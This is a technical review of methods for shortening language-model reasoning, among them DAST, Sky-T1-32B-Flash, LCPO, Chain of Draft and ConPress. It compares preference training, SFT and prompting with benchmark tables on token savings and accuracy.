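Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and writes two correct solutions, of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 500 and 4,000 tokens. The table shows four ways to pair them. The double rule comes from *DAST* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at China Unicom.

| Rule | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest correct over longest correct | correct, 1,000 | correct, 3,000 |
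| Shortest correct over wrong | correct, 1,000 | wrong, 500 |
| | correct, 1,000 | wrong, 4,000 |
| DAST's double rule | correct, 1,000 | correct, 3,000 |
| | wrong, 4,000 | wrong, 500 |
| Shorter over longer, without labels | the shorter of any two | the longer of the two |

Pairs of correct solutions teach only brevity, because the shorter one always wins.

Training on pairs of a correct and a wrong solution teaches a model to prefer correct ones, and the effect on length depends on which wrong solution is rejected. Rejecting the 4,000-token solution favors shorter text, while rejecting the 500-token one favors longer text. According to *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025), Yang and colleagues rejected both the shortest and the longest wrong solution.

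DAST assumes that a model that got a problem wrong should have reasoned for longer. It therefore ranks longer wrong solutions above shorter ones, for example a 4,000-token solution above a 500-token one.

Without labels, the result depends on which two solutions the researchers draw. In two of the six possible pairs, the short wrong solution ranks above a correct one, and in two others a correct solution ranks above the long wrong one. One of the remaining pairs has two correct solutions and the other has two wrong ones. In the latter, the 500-token solution ranks above the 4,000-token one, the opposite of DAST's choice.

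### Sky-T1-32B-Flash

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1-32B-Flash in January 2025, within weeks of Chen and colleagues' paper. *Think Less, Achieve More* (Griggs, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made it from its earlier reasoning model, Sky-T1-32B-Preview. The team sampled eight solutions to each of 12,000 mathematics problems and paired the shortest correct solution, marked as preferred, with the longest correct one.

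Training on these pairs shortened the output and mostly preserved accuracy on the easier tests. But accuracy fell on AIME, the hardest level of MATH-500 and the harder programming problems. Griggs and colleagues concluded that the model was underthinking, meaning that it settled on an answer without checking it enough.

They added 1,000 pairs in which the rejected solution was the shortest wrong one and the preferred solution was the shortest correct one that was longer than it. In the invented example, the correct 1,000-token solution is preferred to the wrong 500-token one. Adding these pairs restored accuracy on the hardest mathematics tests, and adding another 500 from programming problems restored it on code.

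Griggs and colleagues also pruned the preferred mathematics solutions, using another model to cut each one down to its first correct solution and one more. The whole procedure cost about $275, of which sampling took $190 and the preference training only $60. The NovaSky model card gives these results for about 10,000 pairs:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Token ratio |
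|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 2,124 | 1,417 | 0.67 |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 6,881 | 4,365 | 0.63 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 56.6% | 3,503 | 2,148 | 0.61 |
| MMLU | 82.4% | 81.7% | 1,087 | 799 | 0.74 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 87.4% | 89.0% | 3,415 | 2,265 | 0.66 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 56.8% | 56.3% | 8,263 | 4,389 | 0.53 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 17.9% | 17.9% | 14,564 | 6,199 | 0.43 |

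MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The card lists its saving as 17%, but the token counts give 26%.

The largest saving, 57%, was on hard programming problems, where the model fails more than 80% of the time. Most of the tokens saved there almost certainly came from failed attempts, which a model can shorten without losing accuracy. Griggs and colleagues also chose their extra pairs after seeing scores on these benchmarks, so the close match in accuracy may partly result from tuning to the tests.

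### DAST's longer wrong solutions

Shen and colleagues wanted the model to save tokens on easy problems and keep reasoning on hard ones. They sampled 20 solutions to each problem in the MATH training set and calculated a token budget for the problem:

$$L_{\text{budget}} = p\,\bar{L}_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,L_{\max}$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct solutions, $\bar{L}_{\text{correct}}$ is their average length, and $L_{\max}$ is the generation limit of 4,096 tokens. If the model solves a problem 18 times out of 20 with an average of 1,000 tokens, the budget is about 1,310. If it succeeds only twice, with an average of 3,000, the budget is about 3,990. The model never sees this budget. It serves only to score the samples:

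$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \max(0.5 - 0.5\lambda,\ 0.1) & \text{if correct} \\ \min(0.9\lambda - 0.1,\ -0.1) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases} \qquad \lambda = \frac{L - L_{\text{budget}}}{L_{\text{budget}}}$$

Correct solutions score higher the shorter they are, while wrong solutions score higher as they get longer, until they reach the token budget. In the invented example, the budget is 3,048 tokens and the two correct solutions score 0.84 and 0.51. The wrong solution of 500 tokens scores −0.85, and the one of 4,000 tokens scores −0.10.

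For each problem, Shen and colleagues kept at most one pair of correct solutions and one pair of wrong ones, in each case the pair with the largest difference in score. They then dropped the 15% to 18% of pairs with the smallest differences. Without this step, the model's output got hardly any shorter and sometimes got longer.

They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different combinations of pairs and tested it on MATH-500:

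| Pairs | Accuracy | Tokens | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 93.2% | 4,039 | 1.00 |
| Correct pairs only | 90.0% | 1,625 | 0.40 |
| Wrong pairs only | 94.6% | 4,759 | 1.18 |
| Both (DAST) | 93.6% | 3,309 | 0.82 |
| Both, plus correct over wrong | 93.2% | 3,296 | 0.82 |

Pairs of two wrong solutions made up only 9% of DAST's 10,295 pairs, but including them doubled the output length and recovered the lost accuracy. Adding pairs of a correct and a wrong solution changed almost nothing. The apparent conflict with NovaSky's experience may come from how the pairs were chosen. In NovaSky's repair pairs, the rejected solution was always the shorter one, whereas DAST chose its correct-wrong pairs by the largest difference in score, regardless of length.

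The generation limit probably explains part of the wrong pairs' effect. Before training, the model averaged 4,039 tokens on MATH-500 under a much higher limit, so many training samples must have reached 4,096 tokens without an answer. Those samples count as wrong and score well for length, so the preferred solution in a wrong pair may often have been an unfinished trace that was on its way to the right answer.

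The larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, shows more clearly what can happen without such pairs:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4%, 3,782 tokens | 73.3%, 10,955 tokens | 65.2%, 6,410 tokens |
| Shortest over longest correct | 89.0%, 1,107 tokens | 36.7%, 2,580 tokens | 63.1%, 2,455 tokens |
| DAST | 95.8%, 2,044 tokens | 76.7%, 7,023 tokens | 65.2%, 5,535 tokens |

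Training on the pairs that Chen and colleagues had used cut the model's correct AIME answers from 22 to 11, a far larger drop than chance would explain. Its correct solutions averaged 855 tokens, down from 9,124. Pairing samples by the length reward from Kimi k1.5 lowered AIME accuracy nearly as much, to 43.3%. DAST avoided this loss and still used 36% fewer tokens on AIME. On MATH-500, it used about 59% fewer tokens on the easiest level and 41% fewer on the hardest.

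### Preferring the shorter solution without checking it

Su and colleagues removed the correctness labels. They sampled two solutions to each training problem in GSM8K or MATH and always preferred the shorter one. Sampling this way takes much less compute, and the method works on problems without known answers. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the second of which also went through reinforcement learning.

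The average output length fell by roughly 30% to 60%. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, which had already been much longer. Correct answers got only 10% to 25% shorter. Su and colleagues plot accuracy during training without giving exact scores, and describe it as fluctuating within an acceptable range.

Training without labels can work because a solution's length is already a good indication of whether it is correct. On MATH, the R1-Distill model's correct solutions averaged 2,907 tokens and its wrong ones 6,521. The shortest of ten samples was correct for more than 60% of the problems with either model on either dataset. The sampling limit of 8,000 tokens also helped, because traces that reached it had no answer and were usually rejected in favor of shorter ones.

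For many problems, a correctness label can't change which sample is preferred. DeepScaleR solved 71% of the MATH training problems in all ten attempts and another 10% in none. Two samples could differ in correctness only on the remaining 19%, and even there the shorter one was often correct. For the R1-Distill model, samples could differ in correctness on 42% of the problems.

Correctness filtering may therefore contribute little when a model solves most of the training problems. The experiment doesn't measure that contribution, because it has no matching run with labels. It also covers only two small models. Selecting solutions by length would fail on problems where the model tends to give short wrong answers.

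By contrast, Yi and colleagues' reinforcement learning collapsed when its length target ignored correctness. A likely reason for the difference is that Su and colleagues drew their pairs once, from the original model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new samples as it trains, so shorter outputs lower the length target, which makes later outputs shorter still.

### Training on 400 pairs

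Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used far fewer pairs in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*. They released the work in August 2025 and later presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,389 problems from the MATH training set and kept only the problems that the model solved all 16 times, which left 988 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For each problem, they used the shortest solution as the preferred one and the longest as the rejected one. They stopped training after 50 updates, or 400 pairs.

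Their loss, Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO), compares odds. Let $\bar{p}(y)$ be the average probability per token of a trace, calculated as a geometric mean:

$$\bar{p}(y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\bar{p}(y_w)}{1-\bar{p}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\bar{p}(y_l)}{1-\bar{p}(y_l)}\right)$$

Like SimPO and unlike DPO, LCPO needs no reference model and averages the log-probability over the length of the trace, but it has no margin $\gamma$ or scale $\beta$. Instead, using odds gives it a scale that depends on the model's confidence. A small change in the average log-probability changes the log-odds by $1/(1-\bar{p})$ times as much, which is 4 times at $\bar{p} = 0.75$ and 10 times at 0.9.

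If the rejected trace always had an average probability of 0.5, its log-odds would be zero and the LCPO loss would reduce to $-\log \bar{p}(y_w)$, the SFT loss per token. LCPO instead uses the log-odds of a real long trace.

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the results were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.8% | 93.0% | 1,677 | 796 | 0.47 |
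| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 91.4% | 4,223 | 2,033 | 0.48 |
| Minerva-Math | 36.8% | 39.0% | 5,926 | 2,079 | 0.35 |
| AMC 2023 | 88.0% | 86.9% | 6,966 | 3,108 | 0.45 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.8% | 56.1% | 8,789 | 4,222 | 0.48 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.5% | 48.8% | 13,411 | 6,892 | 0.51 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 52.5% | 9,237 | 4,301 | 0.47 |

Minerva-Math and OlympiadBench also contain difficult mathematics problems. The AIME and AMC scores are averaged over 16 attempts per problem, so they vary less than most scores in this field. The 1.5-billion-parameter model saved slightly more, and its accuracy changed by less than half a point on each mathematics test. The larger model lost 0.7 to 2.7 points of accuracy on all three hard contests. Each loss could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the method slightly lowers accuracy on hard problems.

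Hong and colleagues credit part of the saving to the filter. Training on problems that the model solved only sometimes, with the shortest correct solution preferred to the longest wrong one, gave a token ratio of 0.58 on MATH-500. Training on problems that it never solved, where both solutions in each pair were wrong, gave 0.74 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 92.0%. This supports Su and colleagues' finding that a model can learn brevity from pairs without correct answers. But the never-solved group had only 52 problems, and three passes over them would make about 20 updates instead of 50.

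The training setup may also explain the filter's success. Hong and colleagues limited the training text to about 2,300 tokens. They report in their August 2025 preprint that the preferred solutions averaged 2,232 tokens on the easy problems and over 3,600 on the others. Many of the longer preferred solutions were probably cut off before the end, so the model had fewer examples of how to stop. The rejected solutions to easy problems averaged 6,662 tokens, so training mostly used only their first third.

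Hong and colleagues also tested the released 7-billion-parameter DAST model. In Shen and colleagues' test, which ran each problem once, DAST had raised the model's AIME score from 60.0% to 70.0%. Hong and colleagues ran each problem 16 times, and the DAST model scored 50.8%, compared with 51.5% for the original model. It used 35% fewer tokens on GSM8K but 15% more on AIME and 37% more on Minerva-Math. DAST seems to shift tokens from easy problems to hard ones, but the extra tokens did not improve this model's accuracy.

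### When the preferred solution becomes less likely

Like DPO's loss, those of SimPO and LCPO can fall while the preferred solution becomes less probable. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that length makes this more likely with DPO. They compare how strongly the loss responds to a change in each solution's probability:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

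A long text has a far lower total probability than a short one. So when the preferred solution is the shorter one, the ratio is close to zero, and DPO mainly lowers the probability of the long solution. Liu and colleagues conclude that this doesn't necessarily make the short one more likely.

The ratio exaggerates the imbalance because training acts through the logarithms of the two probabilities, and DPO's loss responds equally to a change in either logarithm. But the long solution has more tokens whose probability training lowers. Both solutions also come from the same model and share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one can lower the other. The lost probability then goes to other text, which no one has checked for correctness. Liu and colleagues studied chat models, and their argument is a derivation, so it doesn't show how large the problem is for reasoning traces.

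Adding an SFT term, as RPO does, protects the preferred solution's probability but saves fewer tokens. ORPO adds such a term to the same comparison of odds that LCPO uses. In Hong and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, ORPO's token ratio was 0.74, compared with 0.48 for LCPO.

### How much training is too much

Overshooting is the better-documented risk. Shen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model lost half of its correct AIME answers, while Hong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost little with the same kind of pairs. The amount of training may explain much of the difference. These runs all trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to prefer short correct solutions to long correct ones:

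| Run | Loss | Pairs | Learning rate | Token ratio on MATH-500 | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | SimPO | 400 | 0.0000005 | 0.89 | 0.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | DPO | 400 | 0.000005 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Hong and colleagues | LCPO | 400 | 0.000005 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Shen and colleagues | SimPO | about 9,400 | 0.000005 | 0.40 | 3.2 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. Hong and colleagues gave SimPO a tenth of the learning rate they gave LCPO, so their comparison is weak evidence of which loss is better. In the preprint, SimPO trained for 350 updates instead of 50 and saved 32% of the tokens, with a drop of 2.6 points. Shen and colleagues used the higher learning rate, more than 20 times as many pairs, and a $\beta$ of 200, about a hundred times the usual value.

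NovaSky also trained on about 10,000 pairs. It used the lower learning rate but still had to repair its model's accuracy on hard problems. A developer who trains only on pairs of correct solutions therefore needs to test the model on hard problems during training and stop before accuracy falls. MATH-500 alone would be a poor test, because the 32-billion-parameter model lost 5 points on it and 37 on AIME.

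## Prompts, one-round fine-tuning and preference pairs tested on the same models (2025 to early 2026)

Fine-tuning a model to write less is only worthwhile if it works better than prompting it to. On non-reasoning models, Munkhbat and colleagues found that training on the shortest of 16 samples reduced output length only slightly more than the instruction to "be concise". Several papers from 2025 and 2026 allow a similar comparison on reasoning models. On the most widely tested one, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a prompt worked about as well as preference training on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, neither method shortened the output much without reducing accuracy.

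### Chain of Draft on reasoning models

Zhao and colleagues, who retested TokenSkip and step-entropy pruning, also tried Chain of Draft, the prompt for steps of at most five words, on the two R1-Distill models. They compared it with Munkhbat and colleagues' method, a single round of SFT on short correct samples. The averages below also include the 2023 AMC:

| Model and benchmark | Original | Chain of Draft | One round of SFT |
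|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.5%, 1,701 tokens | 91.4%, 605 tokens | 91.6%, 1,601 tokens |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 93.0%, 4,132 tokens | 91.6%, 2,694 tokens | 91.3%, 3,879 tokens |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 54.0%, 13,960 tokens | 51.3%, 13,372 tokens | 50.0%, 13,841 tokens |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 38.6%, 14,478 tokens | 38.0%, 14,202 tokens | 36.6%, 14,785 tokens |
| 7B, average | 73.3%, 8,199 tokens | 72.6%, 7,178 tokens | 71.6%, 8,089 tokens |
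| 1.5B, GSM8K | 85.0%, 2,533 tokens | 84.8%, 1,717 tokens | 78.7%, 1,075 tokens |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 86.0%, 5,420 tokens | 83.8%, 5,044 tokens | 83.5%, 3,874 tokens |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 25.3%, 17,418 tokens | 28.6%, 17,058 tokens | 25.3%, 13,954 tokens |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 26.0%, 16,348 tokens | 22.6%, 15,297 tokens | 20.0%, 13,147 tokens |
| 1.5B, average | 59.0%, 10,178 tokens | 58.3%, 9,527 tokens | 55.6%, 7,892 tokens |

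With the larger model, the prompt saved more tokens than SFT on every benchmark, and average accuracy was a point higher than with SFT. With the smaller model, SFT saved 22% of tokens and the prompt only 6%, but SFT lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points and the prompt by 0.7, so neither method is clearly better there.

The prompt shortened solutions to easy problems far more than solutions to hard ones. With it, the larger model used 35.5% of its original tokens on GSM8K and 98% on the 2025 AIME. (The paper's text gives the GSM8K reduction as 35.5%, but it was 64.5%.) The larger model's overall saving in the table is only 12% because the long AIME traces dominate the average token count. If every benchmark counted equally, the saving would be 26%.

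Part of the reason may be that less of a trace comes after the first correct answer on hard problems, as Chen and colleagues had found with QwQ-32B-Preview. *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share is 43% on GSM8K and 9% on the 2025 AIME for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. So on AIME there is little to cut after the answer, and a limit on words per step doesn't limit the number of steps the model takes to find it. On GSM8K, the prompt removed more than 43% of the tokens, so it must also have shortened the work before the answer.

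Drafts lowered accuracy less here than they had in chat models. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had lost 10 points on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues also gave no examples, but the larger R1-Distill model lost only 1.1 points. It still wrote 605 tokens per problem, about eight times as many as GPT-4o wrote in its drafts, so it had far more room to work out the answer.

Small differences between AIME scores in this table mean little. The paper reports 64 attempts per problem, but nearly all of its AIME scores are multiples of 1/150, as five attempts at each of 30 problems would produce. With five attempts, chance could easily shift a score by 3 points.

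### Asking for concise reasoning, or for none

Deng and colleagues also tested a simple instruction to be concise. On questions from the MATH dataset, it shortened the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 23.3% and that of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a newer reasoning model, by 24.6%.

Some of that reduction may have nothing to do with the request for brevity. Adding an ordinary statement to the prompt shortened reasoning by 15.1% on the R1-Distill model and 8.5% on the Qwen3 model. Adding an empty placeholder for another question shortened it by 17.3% and 14.6%. For the R1-Distill model, a sentence that didn't ask for brevity therefore produced nearly two thirds of the instruction's effect. This comparison covers only length, not accuracy.

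A prompt can also force much larger savings. A technique called NoThinking puts an empty reasoning section in the prompt, so the model goes straight to its written solution. In Deng and colleagues' test, this cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's token use on MATH-500 from 3,136 to 779, but its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 79.4%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports a larger loss for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which used 80% fewer tokens over three benchmarks but lost an average of 12.7 points of accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy fell from 29.4% to 14.0%.

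### One round of SFT gives contradictory results

Deng and colleagues trained three models on their shortest correct samples. They also trained them with DPO, pairing the shortest correct solution with the longest correct one. These are average changes over five mathematics benchmarks, each with equal weight:

| Model | Tokens after SFT | Accuracy after SFT (points) | Tokens after DPO | Accuracy after DPO (points) |
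|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −5.9% | +0.2 | −13.1% | −0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.5% | +0.6 | −31.4% | −2.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.1% | −0.1 | −32.2% | +0.8 |

SFT had almost no effect on the R1-Distill models. Chen and colleagues' first experiment had a similar result, with SFT saving 2%. On their own, these results would suggest that a model learns little from imitating its own shortest samples.

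Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found the opposite. They sampled eight solutions to each of 3,200 mathematics problems and kept the shortest correct ones, which left about 2,500 examples for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After SFT on these, the model used 65% fewer tokens on MATH-500, but its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 78.2% on that benchmark and from 55.7% to 20.0% on the 2024 AIME.

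The table below shows all three papers' results for this model. Each entry gives the token ratio and the change in accuracy, in points. The AIME column uses the 2024 problems for Arora and Zanette and the 2025 problems for the others.

| Method | Tested by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Draft | Zhao and colleagues | 0.36, −1.1 | 0.65, −1.4 | 0.98, −0.6 |
| SFT | Zhao and colleagues | 0.94, −0.9 | 0.94, −1.7 | 1.02, −2.0 |
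| SFT | Deng and colleagues | 1.00, +1.1 | 1.00, +1.2 | 0.99, +3.8 |
| SFT | Arora and Zanette | 0.27, −4.7 | 0.35, −15.1 | 0.43, −35.7 |
| DPO | Deng and colleagues | 0.61, −0.2 | 0.61, −1.2 | 0.78, −5.8 |
| DPO | Arora and Zanette | 0.33, −5.6 | 0.83, −2.7 | 1.00, −4.4 |

The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Arora and Zanette tried three rates and chose 0.000005 because it shortened the responses. Deng and colleagues used a rate four times as high for their own method. If they also used that rate for this baseline, their run changed the model less than Arora and Zanette's did, despite making larger updates.

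Another possibility is that Arora and Zanette's model learned to skip its reasoning. After SFT, it scored 78.2% on MATH-500 and 87.9% on GSM8K, close to the 79.4% and 87.0% that Deng and colleagues measured with NoThinking. If the model skipped its reasoning in even a few of the eight samples and still got the answer right, those samples would usually be the shortest, and training would teach it to skip more often. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the prompt already contained the marker that opens the reasoning, which makes skipping harder. This explanation rests only on the scores, and confirming it would require reading the traces.

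Whatever the cause, the same recipe on the same model has produced MATH-500 token ratios ranging from 0.35 to 1.00. A developer can't assume that one round of SFT will be harmless or effective.

### Preference pairs against prompts

DPO shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's output on MATH-500 in both tests. The token ratio was 0.61 for Deng and colleagues and 0.83 for Arora and Zanette, who found that only the highest of their three learning rates shortened responses. The Chain of Draft prompt had a ratio of 0.65, with a loss of accuracy similar to that of Deng and colleagues' DPO run. On GSM8K, the prompt saved more tokens than that run.

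On the hard AIME problems, Chain of Draft hardly shortened the traces or changed accuracy. DPO lowered AIME accuracy by 0.9 to 5.8 points in all five runs in these two papers, and two of those runs saved almost no tokens on AIME. Any one of these losses could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all five are.

Comparing results across papers is risky, because the generation limits, problems and attempts differ. *O1-Pruner* (2025) has one of the few tests of a prompt, SFT and DPO on the same model. The model was Marco-o1-7B, an early open imitation of o1. These are averages over three test sets:

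| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for fast solving | 69.9% | 874 |
| SFT | 73.3% | 880 |
| DPO | 72.3% | 650 |

Here SFT was more accurate than the prompt at the same length, and DPO was more accurate while using 26% fewer tokens. Most of the prompt's disadvantage came from one test set, where it scored 81.7% and SFT scored 89.9%. The prompt did much better on the larger QwQ-32B-Preview, scoring 88.1% with 1,411 tokens, compared with 88.9% and 1,575 tokens for DPO. Larger models may need training less because they follow the instruction better, as the larger R1-Distill model did with Chain of Draft, but two pairs of models are weak evidence.

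The name "DPO" also covers several recipes. Deng and colleagues added an SFT term with a weight of 0.3, which makes their loss RPO, while Arora and Zanette used plain DPO on the same kind of pairs. *AdaptThink* and *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) describe the rejected response only as the longest, without requiring it to be correct. Such pairs can teach correctness as well as brevity. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applies DPO to a model already trained with SFT on its own pruned traces. The SFT baselines differ too. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* trains on the two shortest correct responses to each problem instead of one. A poor score for "DPO" or "SFT" in one paper may therefore be weak evidence about the recipe in another.

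### Is it better just to cut the model off?

Arora and Zanette also tried lowering the generation limit of the untrained models. They write that SFT and DPO appear to do worse than this baseline.

On AIME, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of the problems before fine-tuning, using 6,737 tokens on average. After SFT, it used 5,604 tokens but solved only 20.0%.

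In their own results on MATH-500, DPO reached 90.6% accuracy with 3,364 tokens, while the same limit gave 88.6% with 3,321. The limit also has little effect on easy problems, because few responses reach it. On GSM8K it reduced the average from 1,626 tokens to 1,576, while DPO reduced it to 537 but lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. A limit saves tokens only on the longest responses, and the model gets no credit for the ones it cuts off. A trained model should therefore beat it easily, and SFT's failure to do so on AIME is a bad result.

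### Does reinforcement learning beat prompts, and do prompts beat SFT?

Zhao and colleagues rank reinforcement learning first in their test, followed by methods without training and then SFT. They base this on accuracy divided by tokens, the score that can rank a much less accurate model higher, as it does here. L1, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to respect a length limit, scores 2.86 on the larger model, although accuracy fell by 6 points. LASER, which rewards correct answers for staying under a target length, lost only half a point but scores 1.99.

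The ranking also has exceptions on the score it is based on. On the smaller model, SFT on short samples scores 0.70, above Chain of Draft at 0.61. On the larger model, DEER, which stops the reasoning once the model is confident enough of its answer, scores 1.16, above O1-Pruner, one of the reinforcement learning methods, at 1.02.

The evidence for ranking reinforcement learning first is stronger than the evidence for the rest of the ranking. On both models, LASER was more accurate than Chain of Draft, DEER and SFT and used fewer tokens, so its lead doesn't depend on how one weighs accuracy against length. Arora and Zanette also provide some support, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions more when they are shorter than the model's average for that problem. With a mild length penalty, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.1% on MATH-500 with 2,824 tokens, which was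 more accurate than DPO and used fewer tokens. On AIME it matched DPO's accuracy with 17% fewer tokens.

The ranking of prompts against SFT is much less certain. Two of the three SFT methods in the test were TokenSkip and step-entropy pruning, which damaged the models badly, so SFT as a category looks worse than training on whole solutions does. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which also uses the SFT loss but on fresh samples, has the highest score on both models. Their table doesn't include DPO or any other training on preference pairs, which was the one-round method that shortened reasoning most consistently elsewhere.

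All these baselines also come from researchers promoting a rival method. Training can give a weak result for more reasons than a prompt can, because the researchers have to choose the samples, the learning rate and the number of updates. Arora and Zanette's DPO would have looked useless at two of the three learning rates they tried. A prompt is easier to test fairly, though its wording also matters.

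### What each approach costs

Chain of Draft adds about 15 words to each question, which is tiny compared with the number of tokens it saves on easy problems. It saved the larger R1-Distill model about 1,100 tokens per GSM8K problem and 1,400 per MATH-500 problem, but fewer than 300 out of more than 14,000 on the 2025 AIME.

Fine-tuning reduces total token use only if the model goes on to answer enough problems. Arora and Zanette sampled 25,600 solutions, which took about 100 million tokens if they were as long as the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH-500. DPO then saved 681 tokens per MATH-500 problem, so the model would have to answer about 150,000 such problems to offset the sampling, before counting the training itself. With the saving that Deng and colleagues got from DPO, it would take about 85,000. A company serving many users could reach either number quickly, but a single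 research group might never do so.

A prompt is also easier to undo than fine-tuning. A user can omit it for a hard problem or test another wording in minutes, but a fine-tuned model shortens its reasoning on every problem, including the AIME problems on which DPO lowered accuracy.

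## Eliciting shorter traces before training on them (2026)

Researchers can also combine prompting with fine-tuning. They first prompt a model in a way that makes it write less, then train it on the shorter outputs so that it writes that way without the prompt. Munkhbat and colleagues did this with non-reasoning models by putting short worked examples in the prompt. In 2026, other groups tried it on newer models, using extra questions, instructions to be concise, and requests to rewrite a finished solution.

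### Several questions in one prompt

Deng and colleagues based their method, ConPress, on the finding that a reasoning model writes a much shorter trace for a question when the same prompt contains another question. Asked only "1+1=?", R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked through apples, toy cars, fingers and a number line before answering 2. When the prompt also asked for 1 × 1, it wrote two short sentences for each question.

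The second question can be easy. Adding "1+1=?" after a MATH problem shortened the trace for that problem by 43.3% with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 49.3% with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, about twice as much as telling the model to be concise. Adding a hard problem instead shortened it by 49.3% and 45.9%. With eight questions in the prompt, the reduction grew to 67.3% and 63.0%, but accuracy fell as the number of questions rose, especially for the R1-Distill model.

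The effect also appears outside mathematics. With four questions per prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average reasoning fell from 4,852 tokens to 2,294 on GPQA, and from 2,353 to 697 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Four other open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, also wrote less per question.

In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in o1 and the full DeepSeek-R1. With 15 questions per prompt instead of one, the two models' average reasoning fell from 2,950 tokens to 710, while their average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. The rise in accuracy is doubtful because over a third of R1's gain came from one benchmark, where its score rose from 71% to 97% and o1's rose by one point. But these much larger models show no sign of the loss that Deng and colleagues found in small ones.

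No one has established why this happens. Srivastava and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that a brief first answer leads the model to keep later ones brief. This can't fully explain the effect, because in the test with "1+1=?" the easy question came second, and the model shortened its first trace before it had answered anything else.

### From three questions back to one

ConPress turns these short traces into training examples for single questions:

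1. Deng and colleagues took about 8,000 problems from MATH, AIME contests before 2024 and another mathematics dataset, LIMO. They put three problems in each prompt and sampled eight responses to it.
2. A program split each response into separate traces at the question numbers. With R1-Distill models it also looked for words like "Okay" and "Alright", which often open a new piece of reasoning.
3. They discarded traces with wrong answers and kept the shortest correct one for each problem.
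4. They fine-tuned the model by SFT on each problem alone, followed by its short trace.

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, sampling produced about 24,000 responses totaling 231 million tokens. The program recovered 51,000 traces from them, of which 84.9% were correct. The final 8,000 examples averaged about 1,400 tokens. Sampling and training together took about 84 A100 GPU-hours.

A user could also skip the training and put several questions in each prompt, but in a test on the same model, accuracy with three questions per prompt fell from 91.6% to 60.8% on MATH-500 and from 90.2% to 58.4% on GSM8K. Too little reasoning can't be the main cause of the drop, since the model did far better on GSM8K with NoThinking, which skips the reasoning.

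The sampling figures suggest another reason. Three questions in each of 24,000 responses should give 72,000 traces, but the program recovered only 51,000. About 43,000 were correct, which is 60% of 72,000 and close to both test scores. Many of the failures may therefore come from responses that skipped a question or that the program couldn't split. These count as wrong answers in a test but only waste some samples in training.

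### Results on three models

The table gives the token ratio and the change in accuracy, in points, after ConPress training. All the tests used one question per prompt:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.48, −0.1 | 0.55, +1.0 | 0.53, +1.6 |
| MATH-500 | 0.40, +0.4 | 0.55, +0.8 | 0.49, −0.4 |
| AMC | 0.42, −0.3 | 0.65, −0.9 | 0.70, −1.5 |
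| OlympiadBench | 0.60, −0.7 | 0.74, −0.5 | 0.60, −0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.66, −2.4 | 0.82, −0.4 | 0.67, −0.4 |
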